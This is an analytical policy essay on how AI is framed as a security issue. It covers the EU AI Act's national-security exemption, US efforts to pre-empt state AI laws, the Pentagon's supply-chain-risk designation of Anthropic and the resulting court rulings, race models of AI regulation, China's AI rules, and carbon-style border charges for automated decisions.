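A claim that something threatens security is only a securitizing move until its audience accepts it. For example, a minister might tell parliament that human review of visa applications lets spies into the country, and ask for power to automate the decisions under secret rules. The move fails if parliament refuses, and the minister has securitized visas if parliament agrees because it fears the spies. But parliament might also agree because software is cheaper than staff, in which case the minister gets the same power even though the security argument persuaded nobody.

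Buzan and colleagues thought an attempt to frame an issue as a security threat was more likely to succeed if it followed the familiar form of a security argument, the speaker had authority, and people already associated the threat with danger. Stritzel (2007) finds these parts of the theory vague and in tension with one another. If the words themselves create the emergency, it is unclear how much the audience and the circumstances can matter.

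*High vs. Low AGI*, a 2025 paper on artificial general intelligence, suggests why AI may be easy to securitize. It argues that abstract threats meet little resistance because people have no direct experience that contradicts them. Security agencies can also classify information, which gives them some control over what the audience hears. By this reasoning, a government should find it easier to securitize a future weapon than a chatbot that voters use every day.

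### Audiences, context and routine

The political scientist Thierry Balzacq objected that the Copenhagen School paid too little attention to the audience. According to E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*, the School treats the audience as receptive and simply accepting or rejecting a claim. Balzacq argued that a claim succeeds only if it fits what the audience already fears and the circumstances in which it hears the claim. He also separated formal support, such as a vote in parliament, from moral support, which means that the public agrees, and a government can win either without the other.

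Didier Bigo, a French scholar who studied migration and policing, thinks that routine practice matters more than speeches. Border guards and database managers sort travellers into safe and suspicious every day without a minister declaring an emergency. On this view, an intelligence agency that buys AI under a classified contract has already removed the decision from public debate, and a researcher who looked only for speeches would miss it. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the US, the EU and China, similarly argues that securitization theory explains how AI reached the security agenda but offers little insight into what governments then do about it.

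### The security exemption in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exemption covers private contractors as well as armies and intelligence services. But because the purpose must be exclusive, if an intelligence service lends its camera software to a city police force to fight ordinary crime, the act applies to that use. Police forces have no general exemption, although they register many of their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see.

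In 2021 the European Commission proposed to exempt only military systems from the AI Act. National governments added defence and national security to the exemption in 2022, and the European Parliament accepted the wider version in the final negotiations. The governments cited the EU's treaties, which leave national security to each member state.

The Parliament therefore gave its formal support, but the Copenhagen account of an emergency fits this case poorly. Nobody had to break a rule or claim that Europe's survival was at stake, because the treaties had already reserved the subject for national governments. Bigo's emphasis on routine fits better, since the exemption repeated a familiar division of powers. The Parliament may also have conceded the exemption to get agreement on the rest of the act. Records of the negotiations could show whether that was its members' motive or whether they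 feared a threat.

The EU's AI Act leaves the question of how far armed forces and intelligence services may delegate to AI outside the EU's ordinary lawmaking. The act will require a bank to have people who can oversee its credit-scoring software, but it requires nothing similar of an intelligence service whose software puts people on a watchlist. National parliaments can still write such a rule, and human rights law still applies. In a 2020 case about phone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security.

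### Washington and the state AI laws

A national government pre-empts state or provincial laws when it overrides them. Supporters of pre-empting American state AI laws argue that differing state rules would slow US companies and help China. US officials make a similar argument against a moratorium on AI.

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws regulating AI. If the ban had become law, Illinois probably could not have enforced the therapy act it adopted that August.

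The vote is poor evidence that the House accepted the argument about China, because the ban was a small part of a bill more than 1,000 pages long. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known the ban was in it and would have voted no if she had.

The Senate looked more closely at the ban on state AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote it so that states that kept regulating AI would risk losing federal broadband money. Republican governors and state attorneys general still objected, and on July 1 the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, despite the security argument for it. Many senators probably did consider China a threat, but they could still doubt that Tennessee's protection for singers' voices made that threat worse.

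Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he described a race with adversaries for AI supremacy. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and again threatened broadband funding. But a president can't repeal a state law by order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that no federal agency can either. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the group has contested every federal attempt to override these laws since that December.

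In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, tried an ordinary political compromise, offering opponents something in return for their votes. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes their 269-page bill, which would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

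According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, there was still no comprehensive federal AI law by late October, and a legal fight over Colorado's rules had become the test case. The security argument had not persuaded Congress, so states still decided how to limit AI within their borders, though the threat of a lawsuit or a lost grant may have discouraged some from doing so.

Even if Congress pre-empted state laws, it would be moving the decision from one elected legislature to another. Voters would lose most if Congress pre-empted those laws without passing rules of its own.

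### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon went further than either of these cases. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's AI model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. It kept the one on autonomous warfare because it believed Claude could not yet carry it out reliably, and the one on surveillance because it believed existing law had not anticipated what AI could do (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

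On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential to national security.

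Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump accused it of putting American lives and national security at risk, and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He also barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3.

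Trump and Hegseth were the securitizing actors, and the referent objects were American troops and the nation. The audience is harder to identify. Several federal agencies began to comply the same day, but they take orders from the president. The courts could refuse, and they disagreed. The designation rested on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court:

| | District court in California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
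|---|---|---|
| **Law behind the designation** | A provision that Congress passed after a 2010 warning about attacks on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Who can pose the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Why the department excluded Anthropic** | To punish its public criticism | Because it refused an essential contract term |
| **Chance to respond** | Inadequate | Adequate |
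| **Result** | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found the government's security case weak. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It did not challenge Anthropic's evidence that the company can't access, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon has installed it. Its remaining argument was that it no longer trusted the company. Lin agreed that courts owe the government deference on security, but wrote that an "empty invocation of national security" did not entitle it to punish critics.

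In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A dispute about an overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

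Lin had considered similar incidents and gave them much less weight. In one, the Centers for Disease Control had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem after learning of it. In the other, an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department he had no objection.

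The appeals judges also disagreed about what the 2018 act means when it covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to include any skilful control, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive acts by "nefarious actors". She warned that, under the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce limits on its product could count as a risk. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, shares her concern.

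At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Such opacity is a reason for the Pentagon to be careful with any advanced AI model, but a weak reason to exclude only Anthropic's.

The appeals court had also taken the war into account in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the financial risk to one company against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

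So one audience accepted the security claim and another rejected it. Balzacq's distinction is useful here because the D.C. Circuit gave the designation formal support without finding that Anthropic was hostile. The court read the law as making the company's motives irrelevant.

The Pentagon's lawyers defended a narrower restriction than Hegseth had announced. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, reports their assurance in the California case that military contractors could still use Claude for other work.

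On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

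Two decisions left ordinary politics. The first was the choice of a supplier. Instead of buying from someone else, the department used a power meant for security threats. The second, more important decision was whether the armed forces may delegate killing, or the surveillance of Americans, to AI, which officials and a company fought over without a vote in Congress.

Anthropic's restrictions, however, were a company's own policy, not a democratic brake. Hegseth had a serious argument that the president and the American people should control the military, "not unelected tech executives". His demand that all lawful uses be allowed also left Congress free to outlaw some of them. But until it did, the limits would depend on laws mostly written before this kind of AI existed.

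### Why a security claim can be legitimate

Protecting the country is one of the main things voters expect of a government. If a supplier could decide during a war which operations its software would support, voters would lose control of something important. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor it likes.

Secrecy can also be justified. If a navy published how its software detects submarines, enemy crews could learn to evade detection. Parliament can still debate in public whether software may fire a torpedo without a human order, and let a few members with security clearance check that the navy obeys the rule. Such decisions remain part of ordinary politics, even when some details are secret, as long as somebody outside the executive can block them.

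Buzan and colleagues generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, but accepted that a government facing a determined aggressor may have no choice but to securitize. Securitization can also lead to restrictions on AI. In October 2022 the US restricted exports of advanced chips to China on security grounds, although American chipmakers lost sales. People who want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, also appeal to survival, in their case the survival of humanity.

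Restraint that depends on an official's view of a threat can end when that view changes. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for 25% of the revenue. Security measures can also alarm other countries. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes the security dilemma, in which one state takes a precaution, other states can't tell whether it is defensive, and the precautions they take in response leave everyone less safe. In the assurance game between two countries, this makes each side less confident that the other will hold back.

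### Telling framing apart from lobbying and disagreement

Companies that want weaker rules have adopted the same security argument. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines what major AI companies told the government as it prepared its AI Action Plan. The companies tied American leadership in AI to national security. Abiri thinks this turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into questions of national survival. If Congress pre-empted state laws, it would be hard to tell whether it did so because of the security argument or the companies' influence.

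An experiment could measure how the security argument affects support for a pre-emption bill. Researchers could describe the same bill to several hundred legislative staff, telling a random half that it would save companies money and the rest that it would help the country beat China. If 35% of the first group and 50% of the second supported the bill, the security argument would have raised support by 15 percentage points relative to the cost-saving argument.

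Real votes would be harder to interpret. Legislators who opposed state AI laws before anyone mentioned China probably just disagree with those laws. If only members who had received large donations from AI companies changed sides, lobbying would be the better explanation. Framing would be a more likely explanation if members changed sides after a security briefing, whatever their donors wanted. These comparisons need a vote on pre-emption alone, which the House didn't hold in 2025.

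Timing can show whether officials found a security reason only after making their decision. The Pentagon's four-page case against Anthropic was dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation. The stated danger also changed during the litigation, from the possibility that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation to the possibility that it might supply a sabotaged update. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, the official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed the company about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that the security reason was a pretext.

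If that is right, anger at the company's public criticism caused the designation, and the security framing came afterwards. The framing may still have allowed the designation to survive, because it gave the Pentagon access to a special law and deference from the D.C. Circuit.

The Pentagon maintains that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms privately. That explanation would look much stronger if another AI supplier quietly rejected the same contract term and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk too. If the Pentagon merely bought from someone else, retaliation would be the more likely reason for Anthropic's designation.

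## How rival countries respond to another country's restraint

When one country limits AI, a rival can exploit the limit, ignore it or copy it. Suppose a country makes its banks keep human loan officers. A rival exploits the rule if it responds by helping its own banks automate faster and win foreign customers. It ignores the rule if its banks automate at the pace they had already planned, and copies it if it decides to keep loan officers too. A rival that ignores the rule may still pull ahead, but the rule hasn't sped up its automation.

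### The bet against regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri criticises a belief he calls the Regulation Sacrifice. Its supporters think an extra month of speed does more for national security than any safety rule, so governments should win the AI race first and regulate afterwards. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if the winner's lead lasts, rules slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. He thinks none of these is true.

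Leads in AI have been short-lived. On a leaderboard where users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the US had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the narrowing to falling costs, openly published models and researchers who change jobs.

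The best reply is that leaderboards compare individual models and don't measure how many copies each country can run. A country with ten times as many chips can run roughly ten times as many copies of an equally good model, so it could keep its advantage even if rivals match its models. But if catching up is as easy as Abiri thinks, a country that paused for six months could also catch up.

His evidence that rules need not slow developers comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision, which cut the time to authorisation by 40%. Firms that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. In the US, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because firms that complete a supervised test may have been stronger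 to begin with, and the drug figures compare slow regulation with faster regulation rather than with no regulation.

Abiri accepts that bad rules can be expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. He also notes that China's Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months during a security assessment, which suggests that Chinese developers do face rules and that rules can cause real delay.

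A developer can test a model once before release, but a rule that keeps people in charge requires human review, which adds time and wages to every decision. Abiri's evidence therefore supports safety tests better than it supports limits on delegation.

On security, he looks at fake content and cyberattacks in the near term, biological weapons within a few years and, later, AI systems that nobody can control. Deregulation would remove protections against each, such as labels that record a video's origin, screening of DNA orders and tests before release. Rivals could also steal or copy whatever a hasty developer built. Supporters of racing reply that one country's rules can't stop dangerous work abroad, and that a democracy in the lead could set the safeguards. As in the race model, a lead helps only if the leader uses some of it to take precautions.

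### When regulating a race helps

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, used a mathematical model to ask when enforcing precautions would improve a race. Careless teams move s times as fast as careful ones, but each has a probability r of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Let V be the prize divided by the number of steps a careful team needs to win it. If the prize is close and far larger than any income along the way, the average payoffs per step are roughly:

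both careful: V/2 each

both careless: (1 − r)sV/2 each

one of each: (1 − r)sV for the careless team, 0 for the careful one

Both teams do better with precautions if:

r > 1 − 1/s

But teams in the model tend to copy whichever behaviour earns more. Precautions are more likely to spread if a careful team's payoffs against the two kinds of opponent add up to more than a careless team's. That requires V/2 to exceed (1 − r)(sV + sV/2), or:

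r > 1 − 1/(3s)

If careless teams are 50% faster, s is 1.5 and the two thresholds are 33% and 78%:

| Risk of disaster for a careless team | Better for the teams | What they tend to do | Effect of enforcing precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Precautions | Take precautions | Little |
| 33% to 78% | Precautions | Skip them | Raises payoffs |
| Below 33% | Speed | Skip them | Lowers payoffs |

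With more teams the middle band grows, because it becomes more likely that at least one is careless and wins.

The result changes when the prize is distant, because teams then depend on the income from each step, which they lose if they are caught cutting corners. Careful teams do well, as do teams that start carefully and then copy their opponent's last move. Han and colleagues also find some low-risk cases in which teams are too careful, and encouraging them to take risks would raise payoffs.

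These payoffs cover only the racers, so enforcing precautions could be worthwhile at a much lower risk of disaster if a disaster would also harm people outside the race. The rules in the model also apply to every team, whereas a national law applies only to one country's teams. A country that takes precautions alone gets almost nothing when the prize is close, and no rival has a reason to copy it. Rivals have more reason to reciprocate when the prize is distant.

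### China's own limits on AI

American officials mention China more than any other rival, and China restricts AI too. Many of its rules mainly protect the state's control over information. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require services offered to the public to register their algorithms, pass security assessments and respect "core socialist values". According to Abiri, the government dropped a plan to license every service in advance, partly to help the industry. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

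Since September 2025, providers have also had to put visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content, as University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* explains. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI were penalised for breaking the labelling rules. The rules make content easier to trace and censor, but a company can follow all of them while handing every decision to AI.

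China's rules on emotionally interactive AI, in force since July 15, 2026, have mixed aims. They address emotional dependence, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw the draft as a significant move beyond controlling content. But Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* lists a user-identification requirement in the final version, which could help the authorities link private conversations to real people. The rules exclude customer-service bots and productivity tools, as Tech Jacks Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance* notes, so they hardly affect delegation at work.

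Other Chinese rules do keep people in charge. Health regulators decided in 2022 that AI may not stand in for a doctor in online consultations or generate prescriptions automatically. That December, the Supreme People's Court told judges that AI may not replace them in deciding cases. Since 2018, firms that use AI to manage investments have had to step in if faulty software threatens the market's stability.

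China's industry ministry told carmakers in April 2025 to stop advertising "autonomous driving", weeks after three people died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance. ChinaTechNews' *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Guidelines* (2026) reports that judges now have guidance on dividing fault between drivers, carmakers and AI providers after a crash. Liability can make companies more cautious about letting software drive, but it doesn't forbid them from doing so.

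A government review of high-risk AI, introduced in April 2026, covers both systems that make autonomous decisions where safety is at stake and systems that can influence public opinion.

Chinese courts have sided with workers replaced by AI. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes Zhou, a supervisor who checked the output of AI models until the models took over his work. His employer offered him another job at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and dismissed him when he refused. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances". The court ruled that this meant events such as a merger or relocation, not the adoption of AI.

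An arbitration panel in Beijing had reached a similar result in a case published in December 2025. It reasoned that the employer had chosen AI to stay competitive and couldn't make its worker bear the risk. In June 2026 a Guangzhou court published its ruling in favor of a graphic designer, whose employer had to pay another 35,000 yuan (about $5,200). The judge said companies should offer retraining or another position before dismissing anyone.

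These rulings make replacing people more expensive, but the work stayed automated in each case. Eli Friedman, who studies labour at Cornell University, says in Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) that the Chinese state has neither the capacity nor the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously. Chinese voters can't defend these limits at an election, so the limits could disappear if the Communist Party's priorities changed.

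### How Chinese commentators read American calls to slow down

When Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down in September 2026, he also urged the US to tighten controls on chip exports to China and to stop Chinese laboratories from copying American models. Chinese experts Qi interviewed concluded that the aim was to contain China. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose enormous investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Another researcher, Zhou Mi, thought Americans assumed other countries would treat the US the way the US would treat them.

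*Global Times* is a state newspaper, so its choice of experts is weak evidence of what officials privately believe. But the suspicion is understandable, because Amodei proposed restricting China while also asking it to slow down. If China's leaders share that suspicion, a call for both countries to stop may produce no restraint.

A domestic limit that demands nothing of China is harder to interpret as American pressure. For example, Illinois bars therapists from delegating treatment to AI, and that rule does not cut off any Chinese company's access to chips. China's government could ignore the rule or copy it without appearing to give in.

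### How restrictions spread between countries

Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's choice makes others more likely to adopt a similar policy. Governments may learn from the policy's results, copy a country they admire regardless of the results, or respond to competition, which can spread weaker rules as well as stricter ones.

Each of these motives would produce a different pattern. Governments that learn would copy rules that worked and avoid those that failed. Those that emulate would follow prestigious countries even before results are available, and those that compete would follow the places their businesses might move to. Charles Shipan and Craig Volden found signs of all three in a study of smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. The effect of emulation faded soonest, and larger cities were better at learning from others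 and less sensitive to competition.

Copying is hard to distinguish from governments reacting separately to the same problem. Suppose a teenager's death makes chatbots a worldwide concern, and one country restricts them. If 8 of 20 countries with close ties to it pass similar laws within two years, but only 2 of 20 comparable countries without those ties do, copying is a likely explanation. Researchers would still have to check whether the news had received more attention in the first group. Drafting records that cite the foreign law, or an unusual clause that appears in both laws, would be stronger evidence of copying. The same difficulty arises in explaining the spread of American data-centre moratoria.

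California and China may have regulated AI companions in separate reactions to the same harm. California passed a law in October 2025 that makes companion chatbots remind children to take a break at least every three hours. China's draft followed in December and required a reminder after two hours, but China had already limited children's gaming time in 2019. Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, describes China as the latest of several jurisdictions to act on harm from chatbots. Writers at Just Security now want the US to learn from the Chinese rule, but this is only a recommendation.

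The evidence that countries copy each other's restraint is much stronger for laws on automated decisions, which directly limit delegation to machines. In 1978 France restricted decisions about people's conduct that relied solely on automated profiles. The EU adopted a similar protection in 1995 and kept it in the GDPR, its data protection law. Brazil's 2018 privacy law, which drew heavily on the GDPR, let people ask for a human to review an automated decision. The idea also reached China, which American officials treat as their main rival. Its 2021 privacy law lets people refuse important decisions made only by automated means.

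Rules can weaken as they spread, however. Brazil soon removed the requirement that the reviewer be human, and in 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed an attempt to restore it, partly because it might burden start-ups. Governments may also study another country's restriction without adopting it. After Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, regulators in Spain and Canada opened investigations but did not ban it. Lawyers in Germany, France, the Netherlands and Britain asked about the Beijing arbitration case, according to Michigan Public, but their countries have not adopted its rule.

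### Which response the evidence supports

No country has slowed frontier AI development enough to show how a rival would respond. The closest test came in 2023, when China held back its own chatbots for security assessments. American developers mostly continued as before. They gained few Chinese users because OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China.

China would probably not slow down just because the US did. Abiri quotes President Xi Jinping calling AI a "strategic technology" and urging officials to master advanced chips and software. But China might not be able to go much faster either, as long as it is short of chips and American export controls remain. Its developers might even progress more slowly if they had fewer new American models to learn from. China therefore seems more likely to continue at much the same pace than to speed up suddenly, though that pace would still let it close the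 gap with the US.

A rival country could still copy another's restraint later. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports, says Chinese officials plan safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, along with protection for displaced workers. The officials have given no timetable, and their plan may have nothing to do with American restraint.

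The outlook is worse for military AI. In 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly built an enormous programme. Some Soviet officials believed the Americans had also continued in secret, so it is unclear whether the Soviet Union was exploiting American restraint or didn't believe in it. Other countries might also doubt a promise not to let AI choose targets, because they can't easily inspect military software. China's ambassador told the UN Security Council in 2023 that states should oppose using AI to seek military hegemony, but the Chinese military is developing intelligent unmanned weapons.

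For everyday services, there is much more evidence that rival countries ignore or copy another country's restraint than that they exploit it. A hospital in Guangzhou gains no patients when Illinois restricts AI therapy, and China had its own reasons to keep doctors and judges in charge. Exploitation is more likely in fields such as software and customer service, where a foreign company can win the business without its government deciding anything.

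## Border charges and market-access conditions as protection for restraint

A country that limits AI at home can also restrict what foreign suppliers sell there. A border adjustment is a charge on imports that matches a cost the home country's rules impose on its own producers. A market-access condition is a requirement that foreign suppliers must meet before selling in the country. The EU's existing border adjustment for carbon emissions gives some idea of what a similar charge on automated decisions could achieve.

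### How the EU charges for imported carbon

European steelworks and cement plants need an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Many foreign plants face no such cost and can undercut them. Since January 1, 2026, the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) has made importers liable for the emissions behind their goods. The European Commission's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* lists the covered goods as cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. An importer goes through four steps:

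1. It applies for authorisation if it brings in more than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year.
2. It works out the embedded emissions, which are those released in making the goods. It can use verified figures from the foreign plant or a default value for that product and country.
3. It subtracts the emissions that free allowances would have covered in Europe, and claims credit for any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad.
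4. It buys a certificate for each remaining tonne and hands the certificates in by the end of the following September.

The certificate price follows the price of European allowances. It was €75.36 in the first quarter of 2026, according to the European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates*, and €82.32 in the third, according to Crane (2026), in *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*. Nobody has paid yet, because sales of certificates begin in February 2027 and the first deadline is September 30, 2027. ICAP's *EU CBAM enters compliance phase and outlines path ahead* reports that most default values carry a surcharge of 10% in 2026, rising to 30% from 2028, which gives foreign plants a reason to report their real emissions.

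Suppose an importer buys 1,000 tonnes of steel whose production released 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If a European producer would have received free allowances for 1,365 of those tonnes, the importer owes certificates for the other 635. At the first-quarter price, they cost about €47,900. If the foreign steelworks has already paid €10,000 in carbon costs at home, the importer owes about €37,900. Free allowances are due to end in 2034, when the same steel would need all 2,000 certificates. At the same price, they would cost about €150,700 before any deduction for carbon costs paid abroad.

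The EU settled the rules for this credit in November 2026. Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, explains that the credit covers only what the producer has paid after free allowances and rebates. Otherwise a foreign government could charge its steelworks for carbon and then refund the money. The EU recognises carbon-pricing systems in China, India, South Korea, Turkey and several other countries.

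A charge on steel can also shift the problem to companies that make things from steel. If steel becomes more expensive in Europe, a European maker of steel parts may lose orders to a foreign competitor whose finished parts escape the charge. On December 1, 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the charge to 417 such products from January 2028, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). The Commission had proposed about 180.

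CBAM gives European exporters no refund, so they still compete abroad with producers that pay nothing for carbon. The Commission has proposed spending a quarter of CBAM's revenue for two years on industries with this problem, if they invest in cutting emissions.

### How much carbon leaks

CBAM is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on leakage, so the best estimates come from models. *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford, 2012) compared several computer models of the world economy using the same data. In each model, a group of rich countries cut enough carbon to lower world emissions by 10%, first without border measures and then with a charge on imports and a rebate for exports.

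| | Without border adjustment | With border adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| **Leakage rate, range across models** | 5% to 19% | 2% to 12% |
| **Leakage rate, average** | 12% | 8% |
| **Fall in output of energy-intensive industries in the countries that cut** | 2.8% | 1% |
| **Income losses in the countries that cut, compared with the others** | 3 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Border adjustment removed only about a third of the carbon leakage. It protects steelmakers from cheaper imports, but it can't stop other countries from burning more fuel when world fuel prices fall. It also moved much of the cost to countries that had not agreed to cut emissions.

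*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 25 modelling studies and found an average leakage rate of 27%, with estimates from −8% to 90%. Studies of what happened after carbon markets opened found much less leakage, and the paper's pooled analysis of three of these studies found no significant effect on international trade.

Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, found no evidence of carbon leakage in trade flows. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, followed 1,122 multinationals from 2007 to 2014 and found no movement of emissions out of Europe, even though these companies already operated in several regions and could have shifted production more easily than most.

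These results come mostly from years when the EU gave vulnerable industries generous free allowances, so they don't show that a costly rule would cause no leakage. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade*, an OECD working paper on plants in 140 countries, covers 2015 to 2021, when carbon prices were rising, and estimates that leakage through trade offset about 13% of the emission cuts at cement and steel plants. Chen and colleagues found that companies subject to carbon markets shifted investment to places without them. A company may keep running its old factory in Germany and build the next one elsewhere, which trade figures would not show for years.

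An AI rule could cause more leakage than a carbon price does, because cement is heavy and expensive to ship, whereas an insurer can send a claim to another continent in a second.

### The same charge applied to AI

Suppose a country requires a person to review every decision on an insurance claim. A domestic claims-handling firm charges €10 a decision, but could charge €4 if it used only software. A foreign firm that uses only software charges €5. Insurers therefore have an incentive to send their claims abroad, saving €5 a decision.

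The rule costs the domestic firm €6 a decision, so a matching border charge is also €6, which raises the price of the foreign decision to €11. The domestic firm is now €1 cheaper, as it would be if nobody had to employ reviewers.

| Price per decision | Domestic firm | Foreign firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Home market, no charge** | €10 | €5 |
| **Home market, charge of €6** | €10 | €11 |
| **Export market** | €10 | €5 |
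| **Export market, if the country exempts exports from human review** | €4 | €5 |

The charge does not help the domestic firm compete abroad. An insurer in a third country can still choose between the firm's price of €10 and a rival's €5. The government could exempt exported decisions from the rule, which would let the firm win the contract at €4. That would suit a country whose only aim is to have people decide its own residents' claims, but it would mean giving up any aim of limiting automated decisions worldwide.

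Domestic insurers also face a version of the steel-parts problem. They pay €10 for each decision, while a foreign insurer that sells policies directly to residents may pay €4. If the average customer claims once every five years, human review adds €1.20 a year to a policy, and few people would switch insurers over that. A payments company reviewing thousands of transactions a day would be at a much greater disadvantage. To protect it, the government would have to extend the charge to finished services.

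No border charge helps in a military contest, because there is no import to charge.

### Why decisions are harder to measure than emissions

An inspector can estimate a cement plant's emissions from the fuel it burned and the limestone it heated. But a letter refusing a claim looks the same whether a person or an AI system made the decision, and the supplier's records may show that a person approved every file even if that person spent three seconds on each.

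Staffing records would reveal the worst cases, but they wouldn't prove that reviewers had read the files or ever overruled the software. If a supplier makes 100,000 decisions a month and a proper review takes 15 minutes, it needs 25,000 hours of work, or about 167 reviewers working 150 hours each. If its payroll listed only 20 reviewers, most of the decisions could not have been properly reviewed.

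Most work is also done partly by AI and partly by people. Software might summarise a claim and recommend refusing it, and a person then accepts the recommendation after checking one document. There is no agreed way to measure whether AI made 30% or 90% of that decision, so nobody can say how much of the €6 the supplier owes.

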